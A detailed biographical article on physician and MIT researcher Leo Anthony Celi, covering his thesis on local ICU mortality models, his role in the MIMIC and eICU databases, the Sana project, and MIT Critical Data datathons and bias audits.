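# Leo Anthony Celi: physician, MIT data scientist and contributor to the MIMIC databases

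## Medical training, practice in three countries and a return to study, 1990–2010

Leo Anthony Celi is an intensive care physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. He is also a senior research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a part-time associate professor at Harvard Medical School. He is best known for his part in MIMIC, a set of databases of hospital records without names or other identifying details. Researchers can use the databases for free, and many use them to build and test medical AI.

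An intensive care unit (ICU) is the hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may fail, and its staff monitor them continuously. An intensivist is a physician who specialises in this care. In *The eICU® Solution*, Breslow (2005) counted fewer than 6,000 intensivists in active practice in the United States, where covering every ICU around the clock would take 30,000. He put the death rate of ICU patients above 10 percent.

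A hospital stores a patient's measurements, laboratory results, drugs and notes in an electronic health record, which it keeps for care and billing rather than for research. A physician can use some of these measurements to compute a severity score, which estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital. In his master's thesis at MIT, Celi tried to estimate this risk more accurately than a common severity score, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS).

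### From Manila to Otago

Celi graduated in medicine from the University of the Philippines in Manila in 1990. In an interview for Chief Healthcare Executive, *Leo Celi and the 'Holy Grail of Personalized Medicine'*, he described medical school as "all memorization and embracing concepts that are handed to you." The examinations had right answers, but he came to think that in practice the right treatment often depends on how the patient weighs a chance of improvement against a chance of harm. He also came to think that doctors guide patients poorly in these decisions because they are uncomfortable with probabilities themselves.

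He moved to the United States and trained in internal medicine at the Cleveland Clinic, in infectious diseases at Harvard and in critical care medicine at Stanford. MediFind's directory page *Leo A. Celi* lists fellowships at Beth Israel Deaconess and Stanford, so the infectious disease training was probably at Beth Israel Deaconess, where he now practises. His published biographies give the order of these posts but no dates. If the order is right, all three fall between his degree in 1990 and a job he took in 1999.

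That job was at Visicu, a start-up from Johns Hopkins University. Its founders, the intensivists Michael Breslow and Brian Rosenfeld, wanted scarce specialists to cover more beds. Their product, the eICU, linked the ICUs of several hospitals to one command centre. A camera and a two-way audio line in each room let an intensivist at the centre see the patient and talk to the nurse. The software stored vital signs, laboratory results and drugs in a single database and checked every new entry against a set of rules. One rule flagged any patient on the blood thinner heparin whose platelet count was falling, because the fall can be the first sign of a rare and dangerous complication.

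The first eICU opened in 2000 at Sentara Healthcare in Virginia, according to the trade publication DOTmed, so Celi arrived while the system was still in development. He worked on it with software and hardware engineers. Breslow credits the redesign to himself and Rosenfeld, and neither he nor Chief Healthcare Executive names a component that Celi designed. Breslow also reported a 25 percent fall in hospital deaths at Sentara, but this figure calls for some caution because he was describing his own company's product. Philips later bought Visicu for roughly $430 million, in 2007 or 2008 depending on the account.

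Celi moved to New Zealand in 2002 to join the faculty of the University of Otago, where he drew up safety protocols for intensive care and saw emergency patients, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. In 2006 he became New Zealand's representative on the quality and safety committee of the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society (ANZICS), according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Leo Anthony Celi*. The committee's aims, listed in ANZICS's *Safety & Quality*, include defining best practice for the region's ICUs and promoting clinical indicators that units can use to compare themselves. This was traditional quality improvement work, and his biographies mention no research on large datasets before 2007.

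### Why he went back to study

In 2007 Celi returned to Massachusetts to study biomedical informatics at MIT and public health at Harvard. According to his World Economic Forum biography, he had met inefficiencies wherever he practised and felt that he lacked the skills to tackle them. He later gave a broader reason in *Leo Anthony Celi*, a piece for the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, writing that there was never a "eureka moment" and that it took him decades in the ICU to recognise that the art of medicine is "woefully unscientific". A paper he published while still a student already contains this argument in full, which suggests that the later explanation was not just hindsight.

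In *An artificial intelligence tool to predict fluid requirement* (2008), Celi, Hinske and colleagues accepted that a good randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, is the best evidence in medicine. But they argued that it rarely settles what to do for a particular patient. A trial measures the average effect in a mixed group, and a treatment that helps on average may not help a given individual, or may harm them. Trials also usually test one treatment at a time, whereas ICU patients receive many at once and the treatments interact. Nobody could run a trial for every test, device and drug in the unit, so ICUs had adopted many of them based on small, mostly non-randomised studies.

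Celi has since given a simpler example in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Leo Anthony Gutierrez Celi*. Guidelines set a general blood pressure target for patients with a severe infection, though the best target probably differs between patients and may change during treatment. It is hard to say how much of medicine is in this state. In an informal estimate, Peter Szolovits, the MIT researcher who supervised Celi's thesis, told Chief Healthcare Executive that an optimist would put the share of clinical decisions with a randomised trial behind them at 10 to 15 percent.

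Celi describes one case at length on his MIT staff page, *Leo Anthony Celi*. The patient had two mechanical heart valves and was recovering from endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, that had led to brain abscesses. Clots form easily on mechanical valves, so patients with them normally take anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting. But these drugs also make bleeding worse, and a brain abscess can bleed. The patient was off anticoagulants, and the ICU team had to decide whether to resume them.

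The team asked local experts and searched the literature. They found general recommendations, mostly based on expert opinion or small trials, and nothing specific to the patient's age, other illnesses, bacteria or number of valves. The patient was stable, had not bled during the acute phase and had no surgery planned, so the team cautiously restarted the drug. Staff were already preparing to discharge the patient to a nursing facility. Four days after the restart, one of the abscesses bled massively, and surgeons had to remove part of the skull in an emergency operation.

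Celi asks whether a database of similar patients could have shown the team the likely harms and benefits beforehand. The case explains his motive, but his remedy would be hard to apply to it. One bad outcome does not prove the decision wrong, since without the drug a clot from a valve might have caused a stroke. Few hospitals will ever treat more than a handful of people with two mechanical valves and brain abscesses, and matching patients on more details shrinks the group further. Doctors also tend to restart anticoagulants in the patients who look safest, so a simple comparison of patients with and without the drug would make it look better than it is. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, researchers would need the records of tens of millions of patients to get meaningful answers.

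Celi and colleagues made a first attempt in the 2008 paper, using 3,014 patients from MIMIC, which an MIT laboratory had built from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess. These patients had all needed drugs to raise their blood pressure for more than six hours of their first day in the ICU. The team tried to use that day's measurements to predict how much fluid each patient would receive on the second day. Linear regression explained only about a quarter of the variation. They then divided the fluid totals into four groups of equal size and used a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through conditional probabilities, to predict each patient's group. It was right for 77.8 percent of patients, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

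The model predicts how much fluid doctors gave, although the paper's title refers to the fluid "requirement". The researchers deliberately left out patient outcomes, because survival depends on much besides fluid, such as the choice of antibiotics. A model of this kind reproduces the habits of one hospital, good or bad, and does not identify the best treatment. It suits one of the uses they proposed, which was to let junior doctors learn how senior intensivists had managed similar patients.

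### The 2009 thesis

Celi received a master's degree from MIT in 2009 and a master's in public health (clinical effectiveness) from Harvard in 2010. From 2008 to 2010 he held a research training fellowship in biomedical informatics and was a postdoctoral fellow at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to Harvard Medical School's *Leo Anthony Celi*. During those years he continued to see patients part-time and co-founded Sana, a group that develops health technology for poorer countries.

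In his MIT thesis, *Localized customized mortality prediction modeling for patients with acute kidney injury*, Celi (2009) asked whether a model built from one hospital's records of one kind of patient would predict death better than a general severity score. Designers of general scores pool data on many kinds of patients from many hospitals so that the scores will work anywhere. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, was a promising test case. In a large international study cited in *A Database-driven Decision Support System* (Celi, Galvin and colleagues, 2012), 60.3 percent of such patients died, while SAPS II, the 1993 version of one such score, had predicted 45.6 percent.

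SAPS II adds up points for age, existing disease and the worst vital signs and laboratory values of the first 24 hours. A formula then turns the total, S, into a probability of death, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × S + 0.9971 × ln(S + 1)

A patient with 40 points has a risk of about 25 percent, and one with 60 points a risk of about 68 percent. (Celi and colleagues print the first constant without its minus sign, which must be a mistake because it would put every patient's risk above 99.9 percent.) The constants reflect the patients in the original pool. Celi wanted to fit new constants to the patients at hand.

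He selected 1,400 MIMIC patients who had acute kidney injury and had survived at least 72 hours in the ICU. Of these, 430 (30.7 percent) died in the hospital. He extracted 118 variables for each patient, then used 70 percent of the patients to build models and 30 percent to test them. Within the training data he used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting a model on nine tenths of the patients and checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had served as the check. He then ran only the best model on the test patients.

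Celi compared SAPS with two levels of local customization. Second-level customization usually means keeping a score's variables and recalculating their weights, while third-level customization also adds new variables.

| Model | AUC on test patients | Calibration test (p value) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAPS | 0.642 | 0 |
| Second-level customization | 0.664 | 0.206 |
| Third-level customization | 0.742 | 0.674 |

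AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 2012 paper reuses the 1,400 patients and reports 421 of them in the test set, with a death rate of 28.2 percent. That makes about 119 deaths and 302 survivors, which form about 36,000 possible pairs. SAPS ranked about 23,100 of these pairs correctly, and an AUC of 0.742 corresponds to about 26,700. With so few deaths, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so the lead over SAPS is probably real but its size is uncertain.

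A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's risk of death is 20 or 40 percent needs a model that is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted death rates match the actual ones. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, about 30 in 100 should die. Halving every predicted risk would make the predictions badly wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Celi checked calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares expected with actual deaths in each group. A p value below 0.05 is evidence of poor calibration. SAPS failed and both local models passed, but passing does not prove good calibration, because the test can miss a real mismatch when there are few patients. The journal article on this work, *A Clinical Database-Driven Approach to Decision Support* (Celi, Tang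 and colleagues, 2011), again reported AUCs of 0.64 and 0.74, and gave a p value of 0.53 for the best model.

The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using local patients. The third-level model used three days of measurements, while SAPS uses one, and its two strongest predictors (the highest blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, and the lowest systolic blood pressure) both came from day three. At any hospital, a patient's state on the third day should predict survival better than their state on the first. Second-level customization raised the AUC by only 0.02. *Customization of a severity of illness score*, a later study on MIMIC data, gave better evidence for local fitting itself, because its custom models used the same variables as SAPS and 30 of 39 still did significantly better.

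The choice of test patients also favoured the local model. They came from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same laboratories, treatment habits and record-keeping practices. A 70:30 split can show whether a model has merely memorised individual patients, but not whether it has learned patterns that hold only at Beth Israel Deaconess. SAPS, by contrast, was being used far from the patients on whom its designers had built it. Testing whether a model works elsewhere requires data from other hospitals. *Machine learning for the prediction of all-cause mortality* reports such a test, in which researchers trained a model on MIMIC patients with sepsis and kidney injury and then tried it on patients from two hospitals in Changsha, China.

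Celi would not have seen this as a refutation. He and his colleagues wrote in 2012 that they were "trading off generalizability for accuracy". Under their approach, which they called Collective Experience, hospitals would share the method, but each would fit models to its own records. The natural tests of this approach are whether a local model still works on the next year's patients and whether the method succeeds at other hospitals.

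The 2012 paper began to address the second of these. For the kidney patients, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.875, against 0.738 for logistic regression, but the researchers called its output "undecipherable to a clinician". For patients with bleeding around the brain, the best local model reached 0.958. SAPS reached 0.84, so it ranked these patients well, but it was badly calibrated.

The trial outside Boston, which used a heart surgery registry from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, is the weakest of the three. The best local model for patients over 80 reached an AUC of 0.94, against 0.648 for EuroSCORE, the usual risk score for heart surgery. But the group had only 165 patients and a death rate of 7.4 percent, so a test set of about 50 would contain around four deaths. The local models could also use events during and after the operation, such as a reopening of the chest, whereas EuroSCORE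 estimates the risk beforehand, when patient and surgeon can still decide whether to operate.

Even an accurate forecast of death would not have helped much with the anticoagulation decision either. The team needed to know what difference the drug would make, but a mortality model estimates the risk under whatever care patients happened to receive. Celi ended the thesis by questioning whether clinicians would trust a large database over their own imperfect memory of past patients. In 2012 he and his co-authors raised the question again and called for studies of whether such models change what doctors do and whether patients fare better as a result.

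## The MIMIC databases and Celi's part in them

The records Celi used for his thesis came from a line of research that began in 1975. Researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital, a forerunner of Beth Israel Deaconess, were recording the heart's electrical activity to study irregular heartbeats, and they decided to share the recordings. They built their own computers and wrote more than 100,000 annotations. Merchant reports in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that they expected fewer than a dozen groups to want the tapes, but they posted about 100 copies over the next decade.

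In 1999, two of these researchers, the physician and MIT professor Roger Mark and the engineer George Moody, helped found PhysioNet, a website that distributes free medical data and software. Mark also founded MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology (LCP), according to his obituary, *Roger Greenwood Mark*. LCP builds and maintains MIMIC, and Celi is its clinical research director.

### Four versions

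Moody and Mark built the first MIMIC so that engineers could develop and test smarter ICU monitors. By March 2000 it held 121 records containing nearly 200 days of continuous measurements from over 90 patients, according to PhysioNet's *MIMIC Database* (2000).

The second version was much larger and covered far more than monitor readings. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, began funding a joint project of LCP, Beth Israel Deaconess and Philips, which supplied the hospital's ICU software. The researchers wanted monitors that could combine all of a patient's measurements, detect trouble early and suggest a cause. This required full records of many patients, so they collected laboratory results, drugs, fluids and nurses' notes along with the monitor signals. Saeed, Villarroel and colleagues offered the data free to other researchers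 in *MIMIC-II Clinical Database* (2011). The dates given for its first release range from 2006 to 2010, probably because LCP shared early versions before it published the finished one.

MIMIC-III followed in 2016, with 53,423 adult hospital admissions according to Rogers, Wang and Lu's *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care* (2021). LCP first released MIMIC-IV in August 2020 and published the main paper on it in January 2023. The paper covers admissions from 2008 to 2019. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues have since added patients up to 2022 (*MIMIC-IV*, 2024).

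| Version | Years of care | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 1994–1996 | 121 records from over 90 ICU patients |
| MIMIC-II (version 2.6) | 2001–2008 | about 36,000 patients, some 7,000 of them newborns |
| MIMIC-III | 2001–2012 | 53,423 adult admissions |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | 2008–2022 | 364,627 patients, with 94,458 ICU stays |

The total for MIMIC-IV is not comparable with the others because it includes everyone who came to the emergency department, 141,175 of whom never stayed in the hospital. Only 65,366 patients spent time in an ICU. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap between 2008 and 2012, so a researcher who trains a model on one and tests it on the other may be testing it on patients from the training data.

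### How LCP makes a database from hospital files

For MIMIC-II, the ethics boards of Beth Israel Deaconess and MIT waived the need for each patient's consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the researchers would remove identifying details. The hospital's board did the same for MIMIC-IV.

The team then extracts the data. In the MIMIC-II years, bedside monitors sampled signals such as the electrocardiogram 125 times a second, and staff carried copies from the hospital to the laboratory every two to four weeks. The archiving equipment had limited capacity and sometimes failed, so these signals exist for only a fraction of the beds. For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues made a master list of patients admitted to an ICU or the emergency department and kept only those patients' rows from the hospital's tables.

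Each patient has one hospital number and each stay has another. The team can match these numbers to link a blood test in one system to a drug in another. For deaths after discharge, the team has to use government records. When LCP added state death records to MIMIC-IV in 2022, the number of known deaths among ICU patients rose from 8,223 to 23,844, so hospital records alone had missed about two thirds of these deaths.

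The team reorganises the tables to make them easier to search but deliberately does not clean the data. Johnson and colleagues leave implausible values in because they want the database to reflect real clinical records. Users have more work to do as a result, but they can see how untidy the original records were.

Names and birth dates are simple to remove from tables, but identifying details are harder to remove from notes because a nurse may mention a relative or a home town anywhere in the text. For MIMIC-II, researchers wrote a program that searched about 700,000 nursing and respiratory notes for such details and found them more reliably than clinicians did.

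Dates need a different treatment, since researchers have to know how long after a drug a patient improved or died. LCP therefore picks a random number of days, d, for each patient and adds it to all of that patient's dates:

shifted date = true date + d

The gap between two events in one patient's record stays the same because the date shift d cancels out. But d differs between patients, so two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have been admitted years apart. This made it hard to check whether a model built on one year's patients still worked on the next year's, which was one of the natural tests of Celi's local models. According to the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020), the newer version gives each patient's approximate year of admission as a three-year band, such as 2011–2013, so researchers can train a model on one band and test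 it on a later one.

Anyone who wants the records must complete a course on research with human data, name a reference and sign a data use agreement. The agreement matters because someone who already knows a patient's age, rare disease and length of stay might recognise the record even though it has been de-identified.

### The change of software in 2008

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess replaced Philips's ICU software, CareVue, with a rival product, MetaVision. The two systems stored the same measurements in incompatible ways. LCP began adding the newer patients in 2013. Its staff had to learn MetaVision's layout and match its entries to those in CareVue, and they took almost two years to produce MIMIC-III. Nicole Estvanik Taylor, who wrote about the laboratory for MIT in 2016, quotes Celi calling this kind of work "the bane of medical informatics".

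Mistakes in this work can be hard to notice. If a researcher searches for a drug using only its CareVue code, every patient from the MetaVision years will appear not to have received it. Johnson, David Stone, Celi and Pollard described one remedy in a paper on the MIMIC Code Repository, a public collection of code that lets researchers reuse each other's definitions.

MIMIC-IV avoids the problem by starting in 2008, so all its ICU data come from MetaVision. Versions of MIMIC-IV before 1.0 counted some stays on ordinary wards as ICU stays. LCP corrected this in 2021 after two users reported it.

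### Whether "co-creator" is the right word

Celi had no part in starting MIMIC. The 2011 paper on MIMIC-II lists ten authors, and he is not among them. Its first author, Mohammed Saeed, worked for Philips and had presented the plan for the database with Mark and others as early as 2002. Another author, Gari Clifford, also co-wrote the paper on the program that removes names from notes. In PhysioNet's *Acknowledgments* (2011), part of the MIMIC-II user guide, LCP credits Mark with guiding the project and lists 32 collaborators, including Celi's thesis supervisor, Peter Szolovits, but not Celi. At that stage Celi was a user of the database and had published research based on it since 2008.

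By 2013 he was more closely involved, and co-authored *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* (Scott, Silva and colleagues, 2013), a guide to the database. He also co-authored the two main papers that followed, on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. He is ninth of ten authors on the MIMIC-III paper, in the citation that the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology asks researchers to use. He is twelfth of thirteen on the MIMIC-IV paper, in the full list given by the Brown Center for Biomedical Informatics, and Mark is last on both papers.

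The first author on a medical paper has usually done most of the work, and the last authors have usually supervised it. Alistair Johnson is the first author on both papers. Tom Pollard, the second author on the MIMIC-III paper, used MIMIC for his doctorate in London, then moved to MIT to help build the next version. Steven Horng is an author on the MIMIC-IV paper and the last author on the paper about MIMIC-CXR, a linked collection of chest X-rays.

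Celi's biographies describe his role differently. MIT Critical Data, the research consortium he founded, calls him the "lead ICU clinician" who worked with MIT's engineers on MIMIC-III, which fits the author lists well. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health biography *Leo Anthony Celi, MD, MPH, MSc* says that "his group" built MIMIC. The group he belongs to did build it, but Mark was leading that group when MIMIC-III came out. A 2025 conference biography, headed with his MIT titles, makes the strongest claim, calling him "the principal investigator behind" MIMIC and several related databases.

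According to NIH's *Critical Care Informatics* (2020), Celi was principal investigator (the person responsible to the funder for the project) in fiscal 2020 on a grant of $396,323 to support MIMIC and extend it to emergency care, operating rooms and chest X-rays. The NIH record for fiscal 2021 lists him in the same role, with $399,755. The grant dates from 2014, and an earlier one paid for the work from 2003 to 2013, when MIMIC-II was the main product.

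"Co-creator" is therefore a fair title for Celi's part in the later databases, as long as it means one of ten people for MIMIC-III and one of thirteen for MIMIC-IV. It is wrong for the series as a whole, which Mark and Moody began and Mark led for decades. It could lead a reader to think that Celi had run the project from the beginning. It also overstates his part in MIMIC-CXR, since he is not an author of the main paper on it.

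### The eICU database

LCP's second large ICU database came from the eICU system of Visicu, Celi's old employer, which Philips owned by then. In January 2015 Philips announced that it would open data on more than 100,000 eICU patients to researchers, with LCP as the academic partner, according to HIT Consultant's *Philips and MIT Collaboration Gives Researchers Access To Critical Care Patient Data* (2015). The full archive held close to 3 million ICU admissions. The public part, the eICU Collaborative Research Database, covers about 200,000 admissions to more than 200 US hospitals. Pollard was the first author of the 2018 paper that describes it.

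Celi knew the eICU system first-hand, which probably helped. But Philips had already worked with LCP for more than a decade, and Taylor attributes the project to both organizations without singling out Celi.

The eICU database lets researchers test whether a model works outside Boston, though it has less detail on each patient. The applicants behind *CRITICAL*, a rival NIH project, point out that eICU includes only about a fifth as many kinds of laboratory test as MIMIC.

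### Users, and one finding that changed Celi's practice

About 1,700 people had permission to use MIMIC-II by around 2015. Taylor reported more than 2,500 in some 32 countries in 2016. By 2022 there were over 25,000 in more than 110 countries, according to MIT Critical Data's *Improving Health Research Diversity with MIMIC*, and the 2025 conference biography gives a figure close to 100,000. These sources may not count users in the same way, and many people with access may no longer be doing research with the data.

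Celi told Taylor that MIMIC had changed how he treats patients. Over the ten years it then covered, no patient with advanced liver disease who needed dialysis in hospital had lived to go home. He had seen kidney failure as a complication that dialysis could manage while the patient recovered, but now took it as a sign that patients with advanced liver disease would not survive, and used this in discussions with families.

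How much the finding should influence such a discussion depends on the number of patients, which the article does not give. If none of n patients survive, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10 percent for 30 patients and 1 percent for 300. The prediction could also make itself come true, because if doctors expect these patients to die and advise families against dialysis, more of them will die, and the next version of the database will seem to confirm the finding.

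### Audits of models built on MIMIC

The main criticism of MIMIC is that its data come from one hospital. Celi accepted this in 2016, telling Taylor that using a single centre is "always problematic" because the findings may not apply elsewhere. A second criticism is that the records reflect unequal care, which a model can learn and repeat.

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard examined both problems in *Peeking into a black box* (2022). They studied a neural network that several dozen teams had used as a benchmark. It predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements in MIMIC-III. They tested it on MIMIC patients and on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford, then retrained it on Stanford's data.

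| | Trained and tested on MIMIC | Trained on MIMIC, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Share of deaths flagged | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The model still ranked patients by risk fairly well at Stanford, but its calibration was worse. It predicted an average risk of 7.0 percent when 10.2 percent of patients died, so a hospital that adopted it unchanged would underestimate its patients' risk.

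The low share of deaths flagged reflects less badly on MIMIC than it seems to. At Stanford the model flagged about 121 of 652 deaths, and retraining it on local patients did not help. The researchers counted a patient as flagged only if the predicted risk was above 50 percent, and few ICU patients reach that level. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but also raise more false alarms. The model's accuracy of 89.6 percent on MIMIC patients is no more informative, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would have scored 88.4 percent.

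Predictions were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients in all three tests. In MIMIC, they were also worse for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for privately insured patients, even though almost the same share of each group died. This insurance gap disappeared when the team tested the MIMIC model at Stanford, but returned when they retrained the model there. MIMIC is therefore not the only source of the problem, and records from another wealthy teaching hospital may not fix it. The size of the racial gap at Stanford is uncertain because only about 33 Black patients in the data died.

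Small numbers also limit a newer audit. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) adjusted a MIMIC-IV model on a sample with equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The adjusted model correctly predicted 80.5 percent of deaths among Black patients. It predicted 17 of 18 among Black women on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, but only 2 of 5 among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. With only five deaths, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 percent. The overall rate may hide large differences between groups, but even a database as large as MIMIC-IV has too few deaths to measure many of them.

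LCP has responded mainly by adding data from elsewhere. It released the eICU database and has helped colleagues in Oxford, London, Paris, São Paulo, Madrid and Beijing build their own versions of MIMIC. In 2020 NIH added $97,102 to Celi's grant for a study of the ethics of using and sharing health data, which included a survey of ICUs in richer and poorer countries. LCP also withdrew 15,748 patients from MIMIC-IV in 2022 to keep as a private test set. The test set can expose models that researchers have tuned too closely to the public data, but it can't show whether a model works elsewhere because these patients went to the same hospital.

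Rogers and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, accept that few models built on MIMIC have been shown to work in real care. They defend the database as a place for early work, where clinicians and data scientists can try out ideas together. This is a reasonable defence of MIMIC, but it does not justify a hospital using such a model on patients without testing it locally first.

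### Access and staffing since 2025

In July 2025 PhysioNet blocked users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela from some of its controlled datasets. It attributed the block to a US Justice Department rule on sending bulk health data abroad (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). It did not name the datasets, but MIMIC's clinical records are under controlled access. If they are included, researchers in China could no longer run a study like the Changsha test of a MIMIC model.

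In its *2025 News* (2025), PhysioNet also reminded researchers who use the records with large language models that the data use agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including through online services. It strongly recommends running models on one's own computers. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it does not keep the data.

In June 2026, PhysioNet warned in its *2026 News* that staffing changes would cause "significant delays" in approving new users. Mark died in July, aged 87. In October PhysioNet reported that growing demand was slowing the site, and said it planned to move to new infrastructure. The latest version of MIMIC-IV is still 3.1, from October 2024.

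## Sana, MIT Critical Data and his collaborators

Sana, the health technology group Celi helped start as a student, began in two MIT classes on mobile technology in 2008. Students from both classes wrote its software, which they first called Moca, and formed a volunteer group to distribute it for free in poorer countries, according to MIT News. Szolovits, who supervised Celi's thesis, guided the team.

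The software let a doctor in a city help a patient who might live hundreds of miles from the nearest clinic. A health worker entered the patient's details on an Android phone and took photographs or video. The phone sent these to a database of electronic records, where a doctor reviewed them and texted back a preliminary diagnosis. The system could also send X-rays, ultrasound images and electrocardiograms, which set it apart from similar projects. Because the code was open-source, local programmers could adapt it to their region.

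In the summer of 2010, health workers in Bangalore used Sana to photograph the mouths of 400 people at high risk of oral cancer, out of 4,000 they had screened. An oncologist checked the images, and the workers referred two patients for treatment of precancerous lesions. MIT News called this Sana's "first direct success". The trial showed that the system could work, but not how many lesions the photographs missed. The phones were also expensive; Celi estimated that an Android phone cost $120 to $250 in India, where an ordinary mobile cost about $20.

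In 2010, Sana won third prize, worth $100,000, in the Vodafone Americas Foundation's wireless innovation competition and the $50,000 mHealth Alliance Award, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vodafone Americas Foundation and mHealth Alliance announce winners*. According to Celi's staff page at MIT, the software has been used in India, Kenya, Lebanon, Haiti, Mongolia, Uganda, Brazil, Ethiopia, Argentina and South Africa. The page doesn't list the number of clinics or patients, so some of these may have been small trials.

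Celi's page says he "founded" Sana, while MIT News says he "co-founded" it. Chief Healthcare Executive reports that he launched it with Kenneth Paik, a physician and fellow master's student. "Co-founded" is more accurate, especially as students wrote the code. Celi's page also lists a 2010 award from the Massachusetts Medical Society, but the society's list, *MMS Information Technology Award*, credits Moca to three other people, Nahed, Chang and Kerry.

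Sana had early success but struggled to sustain its projects, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. Its student volunteers kept graduating, and a clinic that depended on them could lose its support. Celi and his partners decided to focus on helping people in each country build their own health information systems. Celi had described a similar aim in 2010, when he told MIT News that Sana was "really about training other countries rather than just giving them the technology". In a later project, AudioPulse, students from MIT and Brazil worked together to develop phone-based hearing tests for infants. Paik was one of its advisers, and the student team included Marzyeh Ghassemi, who also worked with Celi on hospital data, according to MIT CSAIL's *Sana AudioPulse Wins Mobile Health Challenge*. Sana later became part of MIT Critical Data.

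### MIT Critical Data and the datathons

In January 2014, LCP held a weekend "data marathon" and, two days later, the first MIT Critical Data conference. More than 100 people formed teams of clinicians and data scientists to search MIMIC-II and showed their results on posters at the conference. Badawi, Brennan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* that the organisers worried large datasets would make the problem of unreliable research worse. The organisers proposed that researchers share data and methods so that several groups could work on the same problem and correct each other.

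The worry applies to datathons too. Suppose 20 teams each test for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team reports a discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Sharing the data and code lets others check the result but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

Celi saw two barriers to better use of hospital data, according to MIT News' *Democratizing artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors and engineers rarely met, and most hospitals kept their records closed because they worried about liability. He hoped a datathon would also bring the two professions together and show administrators what their records were worth.

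Cosgriff, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Village mentoring and hive learning*, call Celi the founder of the consortium, while Bender, in *Joining the battle against health care bias*, says LCP founded it. These accounts are compatible, since Celi is LCP's clinical research director. By 2019 there was a datathon somewhere in the world every month. Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, reports more than 100 events in total, and Celi told her that over 200 projects were under way. The consortium's local partners raise the money for each event.

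A datathon usually lasts two or three days. Brazil's first datathon on critical care brought together 31 data scientists and 19 clinicians. Doctors proposed questions, such as whether patients admitted at night fare worse than those admitted by day. Staff from MIT and the host hospital had already checked that MIMIC could answer them, according to *First Brazilian datathon in critical care*. Participants then formed groups based on their expertise and interests and began the analysis. On the second day, the organisers reviewed each group's progress and suggested changes to the study design.

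Bender reports that local people set the agenda at these events and usually work in their own language. But when a Brazilian team uses MIMIC, the patients are from Boston, so the team mainly learns a method it can apply to Brazilian records.

Celi and his co-authors wrote in *Crowdsourcing Knowledge Discovery and Innovations in Medicine* that a weekend event rarely produces a truly new discovery or a finished product, and that its main benefit is the working relationships that follow. The best-known of these collaborations began at a London datathon in 2015, where the physician Matthieu Komorowski was on a team studying sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He went on to work with Celi and others on a model that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the best results. The model favoured less intravenous fluid and more of the drugs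 that raise blood pressure.

Unlike Celi's 2008 fluid model, this one took into account whether patients survived. MIT News described it as better than human doctors at recommending treatment, but the researchers had estimated the benefit from old records, in which patients who received less fluid may simply have been less ill. In early 2019 they were still preparing to test the model in patients at two London hospitals.

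### The Pittsburgh datathon on bias

Later datathons also looked for faults in medical AI. Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues, including Celi and Tom Pollard, describe one in *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning* (2025). It took place online over a day and a half in February 2024, for staff and students of the University of Pittsburgh and its hospital system, UPMC.

The teams had to look for bias in GOSSIS-1, a severity score. Its designers had used the eICU database and more than 60,000 ICU admissions from Australia and New Zealand. After a morning of talks, the teams had that afternoon and three hours of the next day to form hypotheses, test them and write a report. The organisers gave them PROBAST, a published checklist for judging whether a prediction model is likely to be biased.

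Twenty-six people registered, but only 16 took part, nine of whom had a clinical background. They worked in five teams. Three included both clinicians and data specialists, and one had a single member. Two teams analysed synthetic records that imitated UPMC's, two used a public dataset from an earlier datathon, and one used both. No team chose the eICU records that the score was based on.

No team found clear bias. Three saw possible differences between patient groups in the score's calibration or performance. Two questioned whether the patients represented the wider population, and two suspected that missing data could cause bias. Only one team statistically tested whether its findings could be due to chance. The results therefore don't rule out bias in GOSSIS-1 or give strong evidence of it. Any difference found in synthetic records would also need checking in real ones.

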